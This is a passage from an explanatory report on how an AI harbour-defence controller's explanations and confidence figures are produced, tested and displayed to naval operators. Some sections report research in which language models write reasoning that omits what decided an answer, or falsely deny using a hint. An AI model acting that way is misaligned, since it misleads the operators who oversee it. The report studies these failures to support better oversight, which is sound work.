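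The mariners accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in one encounter with two oncoming vessels, where the mariners wanted to talk to the other ships and take a route that broke a collision rule. Contrasting two of the planner's own routes could not have addressed those refusals, because the planner couldn't negotiate by radio.

The study by Jose and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that contrastive explanations are an effective way to support supervision, because it had no comparison group without explanations and did not measure whether the mariners' decisions were right. The other vessels also held their course, and the planner knew exactly where they were. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty. The useful result for design is that experienced sailors may want such explanations on request, in crowded water,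 and with alternatives they choose themselves.

### Highlighting parts of an image

The harbour controller's image classifier has no list of costs to display, so a common substitute is a heatmap. One way to make it is to cover a small patch of the camera image, run the classifier again and record how much the score for "suspicious" falls. Repeating this across the image shows which patches mattered, and the display colours them over the picture.

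Boat 2 is following Contact 12, and the heatmap highlights machinery on the contact's foredeck. The operator recognises a drum for hauling nets, which the classifier may have mistaken for a gun mount. The heatmap has exposed a mistake, and it would also have been a warning if the highlighted patch had covered spray beside the hull.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier used as evidence, but not how the classifier used them. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the heatmap for classifying a picture of a dog as a Siberian husky looked much like the heatmap for classifying it as a transverse flute. An operator who saw only the husky heatmap would have found it convincing.

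### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these outputs into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. If it receives the planner's costs, it only has to restate them in words, and another program can check that the numbers in its text match the log. If it receives only the decision and the map, its explanation is a guess, and an operator can't tell this from the text alone. The fixed sentences that Jose and colleagues used leave less room for error, but they can't answer questions nobody foresaw.

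A decision is harder to explain reliably when the language model made it itself. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text is also an output of the model and may leave out the factor that decided the answer, so an operator could be misled by a display that shows the text or a summary of it.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the choice. Plausibility is no evidence of that, so the usual test is to change something and see what happens. Suppose the display explains that Contact 17 is suspicious because it has no identification signal and is outside the ferry lane. The real cause is a false radar reading that briefly put its speed at 45 knots. The classifier gives each contact a score from 0 to 100 and labels it suspicious above 70. Engineers replay the recorded data with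 changes:

| Change to the input | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | Suspicious |
| Identification signal added | 86 | Suspicious |
| Contact moved into the ferry lane | 84 | Suspicious |
| Both of these changes | 81 | Suspicious |
| False speed reading removed | 41 | Unknown |

The label depends on the unstated reason and hardly at all on the stated ones. The fourth row is included because either of two reasons can be enough on its own to produce the label. Removing just one would then leave the label unchanged, so a test that changed one thing at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Also, if the altered data describe a vessel unlike any the classifier was trained on, the result may be a poor guide to how it treats real vessels.

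Researchers test language models in similar ways. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues that biased the question, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options. The bias shifted the models' answers without any matching change in their written reasoning. In a harbour, a model might label a small boat suspicious after the commander's notes mention a possible attack by small boats, but cite only speed and heading in its explanation. Removing the note and asking again would show whether it affected the label.

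Lanham and colleagues, whose tests the same paper lists, changed the model's stated reasoning instead of the question. They asked for an answer without the reasoning, or inserted a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same either way, the model probably didn't depend on the stated reasoning. These tests can't show that the reasoning is complete, because a model may use every step it writes and still be influenced by something it leaves out.

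The problem persists in newer models that reason at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that earlier work on such models found cases where they wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using a hint in their answers. For an operator, this is worse than an omission, because a model asked directly whether the commander's note had influenced it might falsely say no.

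*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which evaluators pose a new question that changes the factors the model called decisive, then test whether the model behaves as its explanation implied. A model that cites the missing identification signal should change its label, or at least become less confident in it, when the signal is present. The paper also proposes using such checks in training to reward models for explanations that predict their behaviour.

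It is hard to give a single number for how often stated reasons are faithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines one cause, which is that the results vary with the classifier used to judge the text. It also cites a 2025 analysis in which Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. That is a fair point for an engineer reading thousands of logs for signs of trouble, but an operator with one contact and one explanation needs that explanation to be right. Until a navy has tested faithfulness on its own controller with its own kind of data, it would be safer to display reasons taken from the planner's costs or the sensor record and to mark the language model's text as commentary.

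### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation may have the wrong effect on its reader. In the RoboLeader experiment, a short explanation cut acceptance of bad advice by about two-thirds, but most other research has had less encouraging results.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from a language model, which was right three times in four. Some also saw a written explanation. Some saw the separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, much as a harbour display might show what the camera and the radar each suggest. The percentages were as follows:

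| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68 | 44 | 62 |
| With separate verdicts | 72 | 36 | 63 |
| With explanation | 72 | 40 | 64 |
| With both | 77 | 35 | 67 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which would look like a success if a study reported only that measure. The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice. They rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The separate verdicts, however, reliably reduced rejection of wrong advice. People agreed more when the two verdicts matched but ignored conflicts between them.

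Participants who accepted everything would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups were. So total accuracy is as poor a guide here as it is in the harbour.

The researchers arranged the listings so that agreement between the verdicts did not indicate accuracy. At sea, agreement between radar and camera may well be good evidence, if the two don't share a fault. Still, the result suggests that an operator who sees two green ticks will take them as proof. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. They have not yet tested either idea.

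*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on classification tasks. (XAI means explainable AI.) People given AI advice with explanations did clearly better than people with no help, by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. Most of that benefit came from the advice, since people given both did only 0.09 of a standard deviation better than people given the advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, this difference was 0.05, which can't be distinguished from zero.

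Haag also compared types of explanation. Those that show which features drove the output, such as heatmaps, had a small positive effect of 0.11, and counterfactuals had none. The difference between the types was not statistically reliable, so it is not a reason to choose one over another. Whether the explanation suits the task may matter more. To use a counterfactual, the reader has to imagine another situation, and there is little time for that when a boat is closing at 20 knots.

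Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, gathered 74 studies and found that people and AI together do worse on average than whichever of them is better alone. Adding explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and noticed that most gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice and without being told afterwards which ones they had got right. Only ten studies included such feedback.

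The re-analysis found that when explanations came without feedback, the human and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the gap. The pattern still makes sense, because a person who sees both the reasons and the outcomes can learn which reasons tend to accompany mistakes.

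This may also help reconcile the car study with RoboLeader, whose participants could check a stated reason against the commander's messages. The car buyers could see the rust that an explanation mentioned, but seeing it didn't tell them what the car was worth. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends showing the data that the software used next to independent data about the world, because software often can't tell when it has misread something. Their example is mud on a vehicle's sensors, which might make a clear road look full of obstacles. The guidelines draw on 120 articles and comments from designers, and still need testing in practice. In the harbour, this would mean showing "speed 45 knots" beside the radar track, so the operator could see that the contact had covered far too little distance for that speed.

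Another approach is to make people weigh the evidence before they see the system's answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) treats this as a separate way to reduce overreliance, alongside explaining the system. Mishra and colleagues note that it reduces overreliance but takes more effort. It also makes reliance easier to measure. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people monitoring drones for cyberattacks, records each decision before and after the participant uses the explanation interface. This lets the researchers count how often people drop a wrong judgement for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct judgement when the advice is wrong. A navy could do the same in training, though not during a live operation.

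### The objection that the system stays opaque

Military funding did much to start this research. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Wood credits the programme with much of the field's visibility, and describes the field's aims as making models more explainable without losing accuracy and helping people to understand, trust and manage them. The programme ended before language models came into wide use, so it left others to do most of the research on the reasons those models give for their outputs.

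Wood doubts that its second aim is achievable for operators. Adding an explanation to an opaque classifier doesn't make the classifier less opaque, and the explanation can itself be wrong. An explanation short enough to read in combat will omit many of the subtle factors behind the decision, and one that includes them will take too long to read. Wood also fears that commanders may treat "explainable" as a box to tick, and assume that anyone with general training can supervise any system that provides reasons. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to engineers building a system or investigating a failure.

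Part of this objection does not apply when the decision comes from an explicit planner. The costs in the table for Boat 4 are the calculation itself, and Wood agrees that simpler military systems are transparent anyway. For the classifier, the best reply is that an explanation can be useful without showing how the model works internally. "No identification signal" is a claim about the world that the operator can check. A faithfulness test can measure how often such claims match what determined the label, just as a navy measures how often a radar gives false echoes. This reply works only if someone has run the tests and the operator has another source to check against, which the operator may not have at 02:40 with spray over the camera.

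### Training handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a different basis for trust. Military dog handlers can't read a dog's mind, but after training with it for a long time they can often tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood wants people to act similarly as "handlers" of opaque AI systems. They would take part in the system's training, see its training data and try to trick it into making mistakes. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it and take responsibility for the result. Afterwards, they would help technicians work out what had gone wrong.

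The harbour operator would then start a watch already knowing, for instance, that the classifier confuses net drums with gun mounts, and does so more often in rain. No single explanation provides this knowledge. An operator who has it may also recognise trouble faster than one who has to read an explanation.

Wood sees several limits to the comparison with dogs. One faulty program can run on many vehicles at once, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. An enemy can corrupt a program's training data. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines that commanders need to be free to lose. Wood mentions one soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

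A more serious difficulty is that operators can become familiar with a system only if it stays the same and they get feedback. Unlike a dog, the controller can start behaving differently overnight because of a software update, and an opponent can present it with something it has never encountered. The controller makes enough errors each night for the operator to learn from, but only if someone tells the operator which labels were wrong. When a suspicious boat turns round and leaves, the operator may never find out whether it was an attacker or a lost angler, but will still grow more confident with every quiet night.

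The handlers proposal is easiest to defend if training gives operators the feedback they don't get on watch. Instructors can replay recorded contacts whose identity they know, reveal the answer after each decision, and repeat the exercise after every update. Tentative results from Berger and colleagues suggest keeping the explanations in that training. Wood concedes that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system, but says they might also dull the handler's instincts and that only research on real teams can settle the question. A navy could test this by training some operators with explanations and others without, then giving both groups recorded contacts that the controller had mislabelled.

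## How a confidence figure is computed and where it fails

When engineers replayed the recorded data, the harbour classifier gave Contact 17 a score of 88 out of 100. That score is an 88% probability that the contact is suspicious only if about 88 in every 100 contacts with the same score are suspicious. The way the classifier computes the score doesn't ensure this, so displaying it as "88% suspicious" could mislead the operator.

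### From the sensor to the screen

The radar and cameras supply measurements such as speed, heading and an image of the hull. The classifier, a neural network, turns them into one raw score for each possible label, which can be any positive or negative number. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two labels, and Contact 17 gets 3.1 for "suspicious" and 1.1 for "not suspicious". A standard formula called softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here the results are 22.2 and 3.0, so the confidence figure for "suspicious" is 22.2 out of 25.2, or 88 per cent.

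With two labels, the confidence figure depends only on the difference between the raw scores. That difference, 2.0, is the log-odds, or the natural logarithm of 88/12.

Softmax makes the percentages add up to 100, but it doesn't compare them with what past contacts turned out to be. It also doesn't correct errors in the input, so the operator would see only a confident alert for Contact 17, with no sign that the speed reading behind its score was false.

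Training also tends to push the figure too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern image classifiers were more confident than accurate, although a small older network was not. They attribute this to the training penalty, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. A network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the penalty by raising its confidence.

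### Checking the figure against outcomes

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove correct. Perfect calibration means that, for every value of *p* from 0 to 1:

P(label is correct, given stated confidence *p*) = *p*

Suppose engineers go back over 200 alerts after learning what each contact really was:

| Displayed confidence | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
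|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 80% | 60 | 38 | 63% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

A reliability diagram plots the displayed confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of alerts that were correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier would produce points on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the classifier is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many alerts each point is based on, and a point based on four alerts could be far from the diagonal by chance.

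Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Engineers sort the judgements into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in bin m, and N is the total. For the table, this gives (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.17) + (0.2 × 0.05), or 0.16, where zero is perfect. The formula does not show the direction of each gap, so researchers often also report average confidence minus average accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident classifier.

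A low ECE doesn't make a figure useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can be well calibrated while giving every input the same number. In the table, 130 of the 200 alerts were correct, so printing "65%" beside all of them would bring the ECE to zero but would not help the operator decide which to doubt.

The Brier score rewards a classifier for telling correct alerts from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. The 100 alerts shown at 90 per cent, of which 70 were correct, have a Brier score of 0.25. Showing them all at 70 per cent would improve it only to 0.21. To approach zero, the classifier would have to give high figures to the 70 correct alerts and low figures to the 30 wrong ones.

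### Temperature scaling

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by one constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. An alert at 90 per cent has log-odds of 2.20, and 70 per cent corresponds to 0.85, so dividing by about 2.6 lowers the alert's figure to 70 per cent. The same division lowers 80 per cent to 63 and 60 per cent to 54. These results nearly match the table throughout.

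Engineers set the temperature using contacts of known identity that they kept out of training. They choose the value that gives the true labels the highest probability. The method is quick and works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order, so the alert at the top of the list stays there. With three or more labels, each contact keeps its most probable label, but the order of contacts can shift a little. Temperature scaling corrects the operator's general impression of how often alerts are right, but if 30 out of 100 alerts are wrong, it doesn't separate them from the 70 correct ones.

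Scaling can also cause a mistake elsewhere in the software. It lowers Contact 17's figure from 88 to 68. The controller labels a contact "suspicious" above 70, which corresponds to 58 on the new scale. If the engineers rescale the figures but forget to lower the threshold to 58, Contact 17 drops to "unknown" although nothing about it has changed.

### Why 95 per cent can mean 28 per cent

Suppose 1,000 contacts pass through the harbour in a week, and 20 of them are real threats. The detector catches 95 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else:

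| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other vessels | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 alerts, 19 (28 per cent) are for real threats. The detector classifies 950 of the 1,000 contacts correctly, but most of its alerts are false because harmless vessels far outnumber threats. The share of threats among all contacts, here 2 per cent, is called the base rate.

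The display should show 28 per cent beside an alert, preferably with the count behind it ("19 of 68 alerts like this were real"), because the operator needs to know how often an alert means a threat. The 95 per cent detection rate, which is the share of threats that trigger an alert, is more useful to the commander, who has to plan for attackers that get through. The 5 per cent false-alarm rate helps in deciding how many operators to put on watch. If the classifier also scores each alert, the display should show the share of real threats among alerts with similar scores, since 28 per cent is the average across all alerts.

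A classifier can pass a calibration test and still display 95 per cent confidence when only 28 per cent of its alerts in use are correct. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 vessels in a harbour are threats. Twenty are too few to learn from, so engineers might train and test the classifier on equal numbers of threats and harmless vessels, where 95 per cent of its alerts would be correct. To adapt the figure to the harbour, they multiply its odds, 19 to 1, by the harbour's ratio of threats to harmless vessels, 20 to 980. This gives odds of about 0.39 to 1, or 28 per cent. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends a similar correction for hospitals, which can use past patient records to adjust their test data to the expected mix of cases.

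A navy has less reliable records of attackers. If threats became five times as common after a war began, 95 of every 140 alerts would be real, or 68 per cent. In a week with two threats, only about 4 per cent of alerts would be real. The display therefore needs to show the base rate it assumes, and somebody has to be responsible for updating it.

### Ensembles

A single network's percentage depends partly on chance events in its training, such as its random starting values. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose percentages the software averages. If five networks give Contact 17 figures of 95, 90, 88, 52 and 45 per cent, the average is 74, but the wide spread is a warning that this figure may be unreliable.

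Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Ensembles improved calibration in both familiar and changed conditions, and worked best when the researchers calibrated each member before averaging. The best results overall came from ensembles of classifiers adapted from large models already trained on broad collections of images.

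Averaging across an ensemble helps less when all its members make the same mistake, and a navy may not avoid this by buying from several suppliers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave language models from six companies the same 41 questions about a collection of financial documents and found that they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between their failures fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under a revised grading of the answers, so its size is uncertain, but it remained positive.

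### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a percentage, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Engineers start with perhaps 500 contacts of known identity that the classifier did not train on. For each, they record the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Suppose it was at least 20 per cent for about 450 of the 500. The display then lists every label that gets at least 20 per cent. If Contact 17 gets 65 per cent for suspicious, 25 for unknown and 10 for harmless, the operator sees "suspicious or unknown".

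The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets, but it depends on an assumption called exchangeability. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), this means that a new case must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and violations of this assumption are "all too common".

The guarantee is also an average over all contacts. With 20 threats among 1,000 contacts, a system could leave "threat" out of the set for all 20 and still include the correct label 98 per cent of the time. Engineers can set a separate threshold for threats, but they need many recorded threats to do so.

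The average can also fail in ordinary ways. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that sets contain the right answer too rarely when harder cases become more common. If contacts are harder to classify in fog than in clear air, a foggy month would be enough to cause this. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, sets designed to be right 90 per cent of the time came close to that rate on familiar data, but on later data the rate ranged from 12 to 100 per cent depending on the task. Statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, but couldn't distinguish the changes that caused severe failures from those that did no harm. A method that adjusts the sets as it goes restored the intended rate under severe change, but made the sets substantially less informative. In the harbour, the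 set "harmless, unknown or suspicious" would always contain the right answer, but it wouldn't help the operator classify a contact.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

Some systems include a detector meant to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that the display can show "unfamiliar" instead of a percentage. Before assigning a label, the classifier converts an image into a list of numbers called features. One type of detector measures how far these features lie from those of the training images. Another type flags any input whose highest softmax percentage is low.

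Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither type of detector measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The feature-distance detector ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from a known class only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them. Similarly, a harbour classifier trained to tell ferries from small craft may produce nearly the same features for an uncrewed attack boat and a jet ski.

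Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an object is unlike the training data. A classifier may have low confidence about a fishing boat at dusk even though it was trained on thousands of fishing boats, and it may give 99 per cent confidence to a new kind of vessel that shares one strong feature with a known class. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and ensembles did not solve this problem. Their criticism applies most strongly to new kinds of object that resemble known ones. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs can still catch cruder changes, such as a lens covered in salt.

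### New terrain and bad weather

A classifier may rely on the surroundings instead of the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify 40 types of vehicle in radar images taken over sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time on other images from those places, but only 22.8 per cent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both training and test images, accuracy in the familiar places was still 75.6 per cent. In the new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy to 30.8 per cent.

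Shaya measured accuracy, not confidence, but the consequences for confidence methods are fairly clear. A temperature fitted in the familiar places would match the confidence figure to the 97 per cent accuracy there, leaving it much too high elsewhere. Ensemble members trained on the same scenes could all rely on the same backgrounds. Conformal sets would lose their coverage guarantee. A detector of unfamiliar input might detect the new ground, but if it flagged every vehicle there, operators would learn nothing about any particular vehicle.

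Shaya also removed ten vehicle types at a time from the training images for one viewing angle, leaving the other types in. The network was still trained on the missing types from other angles. When the nearest of those angles was 45 degrees away, it assigned 89.5 per cent of the missing types' images to vehicles it had been trained on at the test angle. An operator would see the name of a known vehicle, with no sign that the training images for that angle were incomplete.

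Shaya proposes using information the system already has. The viewing angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angles in the library and refer the image to an analyst when the difference is large. The harbour display could make a similar check using visibility, wave height and the position of the sun. Engineers would record the conditions in which they measured the calibration, and the display would replace the percentage with "not tested in these conditions" when current conditions fell outside that range.

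Lehmann and colleagues provide the most direct test of how weather affects confidence figures. They used 16 pre-trained image models to classify satellite and aerial pictures, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent under the middle level of cloud and 15 per cent under the heaviest. Confidence fell much less. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged below 0.04 on clean images but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 under the heaviest cloud. Motion blur had a much smaller effect.

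Temperature scaling made no useful difference under cloud. For the models trained on satellite and aerial imagery, expected calibration error (ECE) at the middle level of cloud was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. The engineers had chosen the temperature using clean images, as a navy would if it had not yet seen the weather in question. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes in conditions, such corrections can make calibration worse than no correction.

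Ensembles helped somewhat, but they made one model worse under the heaviest cloud. Roschewitz and colleagues had better results with ensembles, but Lehmann and colleagues varied only the final layer of each classifier, so their ensemble members shared the same features and probably the same weaknesses. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the ECE in heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration in changed conditions often worsened it in normal ones. A navy may accept that trade-off for a system used in a harbour with frequent fog.

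On clean images, discarding the least confident tenth of judgements raised accuracy on the rest. The most serious result for an operator is that this gain shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because many errors had confidence figures as high as those of correct answers. The researchers simulated the weather and retrained only the final layer, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a boat's camera. For a buyer, the more important result may be that knowing which model was best calibrated on clean images barely helped predict which would be best under cloud, so a navy needs to compare products in bad weather.

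### Camouflage and deception

An opponent, unlike the weather, can adapt to the classifier. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists jamming and deliberately altered inputs among the conditions such systems have to withstand. Neither Lehmann and colleagues nor Roschewitz and colleagues tested their methods against someone trying to fool the classifier, so any claim about how an attack would affect either method is an inference.

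Fishing nets draped over an attack boat's gun mount can lead a classifier to label the boat harmless with high confidence, and the methods meant to correct or check that confidence can miss the error. Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every contact, so it can't lower the confidence for disguised boats alone. Five networks that all learned to look for a gun mount will probably agree that the boat is harmless, which will make the confidence figure look more reliable. If the conformal calibration set contains no disguised boats, the prediction sets will omit "suspicious" more often than the stated error rate allows. The nets may also bring the boat's features closer to those of familiar fishing boats, which makes a feature-distance detector less likely to flag it.

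An attacker might instead use a real fishing boat loaded with explosives. The classifier can then correctly report "fishing boat, 97%" with perfect calibration, but that label doesn't show whether the people aboard intend to attack.

Attackers can use decoys to lower the base rate. Fifty harmless boats that each trigger an alert would reduce the share of real threats among the week's alerts from 28 to 16 per cent. An attacker who has watched the patrol can also wait for the weather in which the detector performs worst, and then neither the usual base rate nor the usual detection rate applies. A navy can gather some relevant data by having its own crews play the attackers, but this covers only the tricks those crews think of.

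### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can also state a percentage as text. When prompted for its confidence, it writes "90%" the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and it may not have done any calculation over a list of labels. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that their stated confidence follows a separate, nearly unrelated signal.

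Stated confidence is usually too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34 per cent confidence and had about a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the same pattern held in the harbour, the confidence figure would be least reliable for the contacts that were hardest to identify.

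Later models differ widely from one another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable. The best two had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. The worst scored 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence.

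In the September 2026 study by Sánchez, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 for most answers and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Nearly all its confidence figures fell between 90 and 100, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in its high-confidence answers when it received only the relevant documents, but it was about five points overconfident when it had to find them among irrelevant ones. The study is small, and revised grading changed several results. For example, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more fell from 72 per cent to about half.

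Stated confidence can be better calibrated than computed probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared the confidence stated by 19 language models with the probabilities produced by Jev, a model built for making decisions. Jev was better calibrated than 16 of them, but three of Anthropic's Claude models were better calibrated than Jev. A navy therefore can't judge a figure only by whether it comes from a formula or from text, and has to test each model on the task it will be used for.

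The confidence figure also depends on how the software asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assigned up to 26 per cent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer to it as a user's significantly reduced the overconfidence. Harbour software could label the answer as a user's before asking for a percentage, without retraining the model.

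A model may not act in line with its confidence figure, even when the figure is reasonable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence stayed informative, but the models still answered when it implied they should abstain. If low confidence is supposed to stop an action, ordinary program code has to enforce that rule.

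### Confidence that an action will succeed or is lawful

Suppose the display reads "Intercept Contact 17: 80%". The number could be the probability that the contact is a threat, that Boat 4 will reach it in time, or that blocking its path will protect the pier. These probabilities can differ greatly. For example, if 28 per cent of alerts are real and interception stops 80 per cent of real attackers, then in 100 alerts the boats will stop about 22 attackers, fail to stop about six and chase 72 harmless vessels.

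Success also depends on what happens after the first move. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an AI agent's current step is correct from the probability that its whole task will succeed, and scores agents on the second. Boat 4 may turn in the right direction and still fail because the intruder speeds up.

A model's forecasts of its own success can be much too optimistic. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems for which it estimated at least a 50 per cent chance of success. For the 87 that proved suitable, its forecasts averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only 10 per cent. The forecasts were still useful for ranking problems, since a solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71 per cent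 of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) found smaller gaps between forecast and actual success, of 13 to 41 percentage points, when models predicted whether they would complete computing tasks.

Mathematics is very different from boat handling, and the model's own choice of problems may have made its forecasts look worse. But if a controller's forecasts behaved the same way, they could help it choose between sending Boat 2 and Boat 4 while being useless as percentages. Engineers could estimate the chance of interception by simulating the attempt 1,000 times with different intruder speeds and headings. They would then need to check the estimate in exercises at sea, because a simulation can't account for an engine fault or an evasive turn that nobody programmed into it.

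These methods cannot measure whether firing would be lawful. Even if Contact 17 were certainly an attack craft, firing could be unlawful because its crew was surrendering or because the ferry lay behind it. Lawfulness depends on facts outside the classifier's label and on a judgement about acceptable harm. Calibration also needs a record of correct answers, and few decisions to fire ever receive a legal ruling. Engineers could train a model on the opinions of military lawyers, but its percentage would estimate how often those lawyers would approve, not the probability that firing is lawful. A display should therefore label each figure with what it measures, such as "Suspicious: 68%", and never print "Fire: 68%".

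## How operators read and act on confidence displays

Suppose engineers have calibrated the harbour classifier for tonight's conditions, and it gives Contact 17 a 68 per cent probability of being suspicious. A display can present that result in several forms:

| Form | On the screen | What the operator learns | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Suspicious: 68% | How often labels with this figure prove correct | The contact is 68 per cent likely to attack |
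| Verbal category | Probably suspicious | The broad band that the figure falls in | "Probably" means 55 per cent to one operator and 90 to another |
| Colour or fading | A symbol at two-thirds strength | Which contacts on the map are less certain | A faint contact is old or unimportant |
| Trend | 68%, up from 50% two minutes ago | Whether the label is getting firmer | Repeated readings from one faulty radar are fresh evidence |
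| Ranked alternatives | Suspicious 68%, unknown 22%, harmless 10% | What else the contact might be | The true answer must be on the list |
| Past record | 34 of the last 50 such labels were correct | How the system has done in similar conditions | Tonight's contact must resemble those 50 |

A percentage is exact, but the operator has to stop and read it. Fading uncertain contacts on the map lets the operator compare all contacts at a glance, but it also makes the uncertain ones harder to see, and they may need the most attention.

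In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tested five sets of degraded and blended symbols for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. Participants could put the symbols in order of uncertainty. Other participants then used three of the sets to decide which contacts were hostile. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) says that the symbols improved performance, but points out that the task was spatial.

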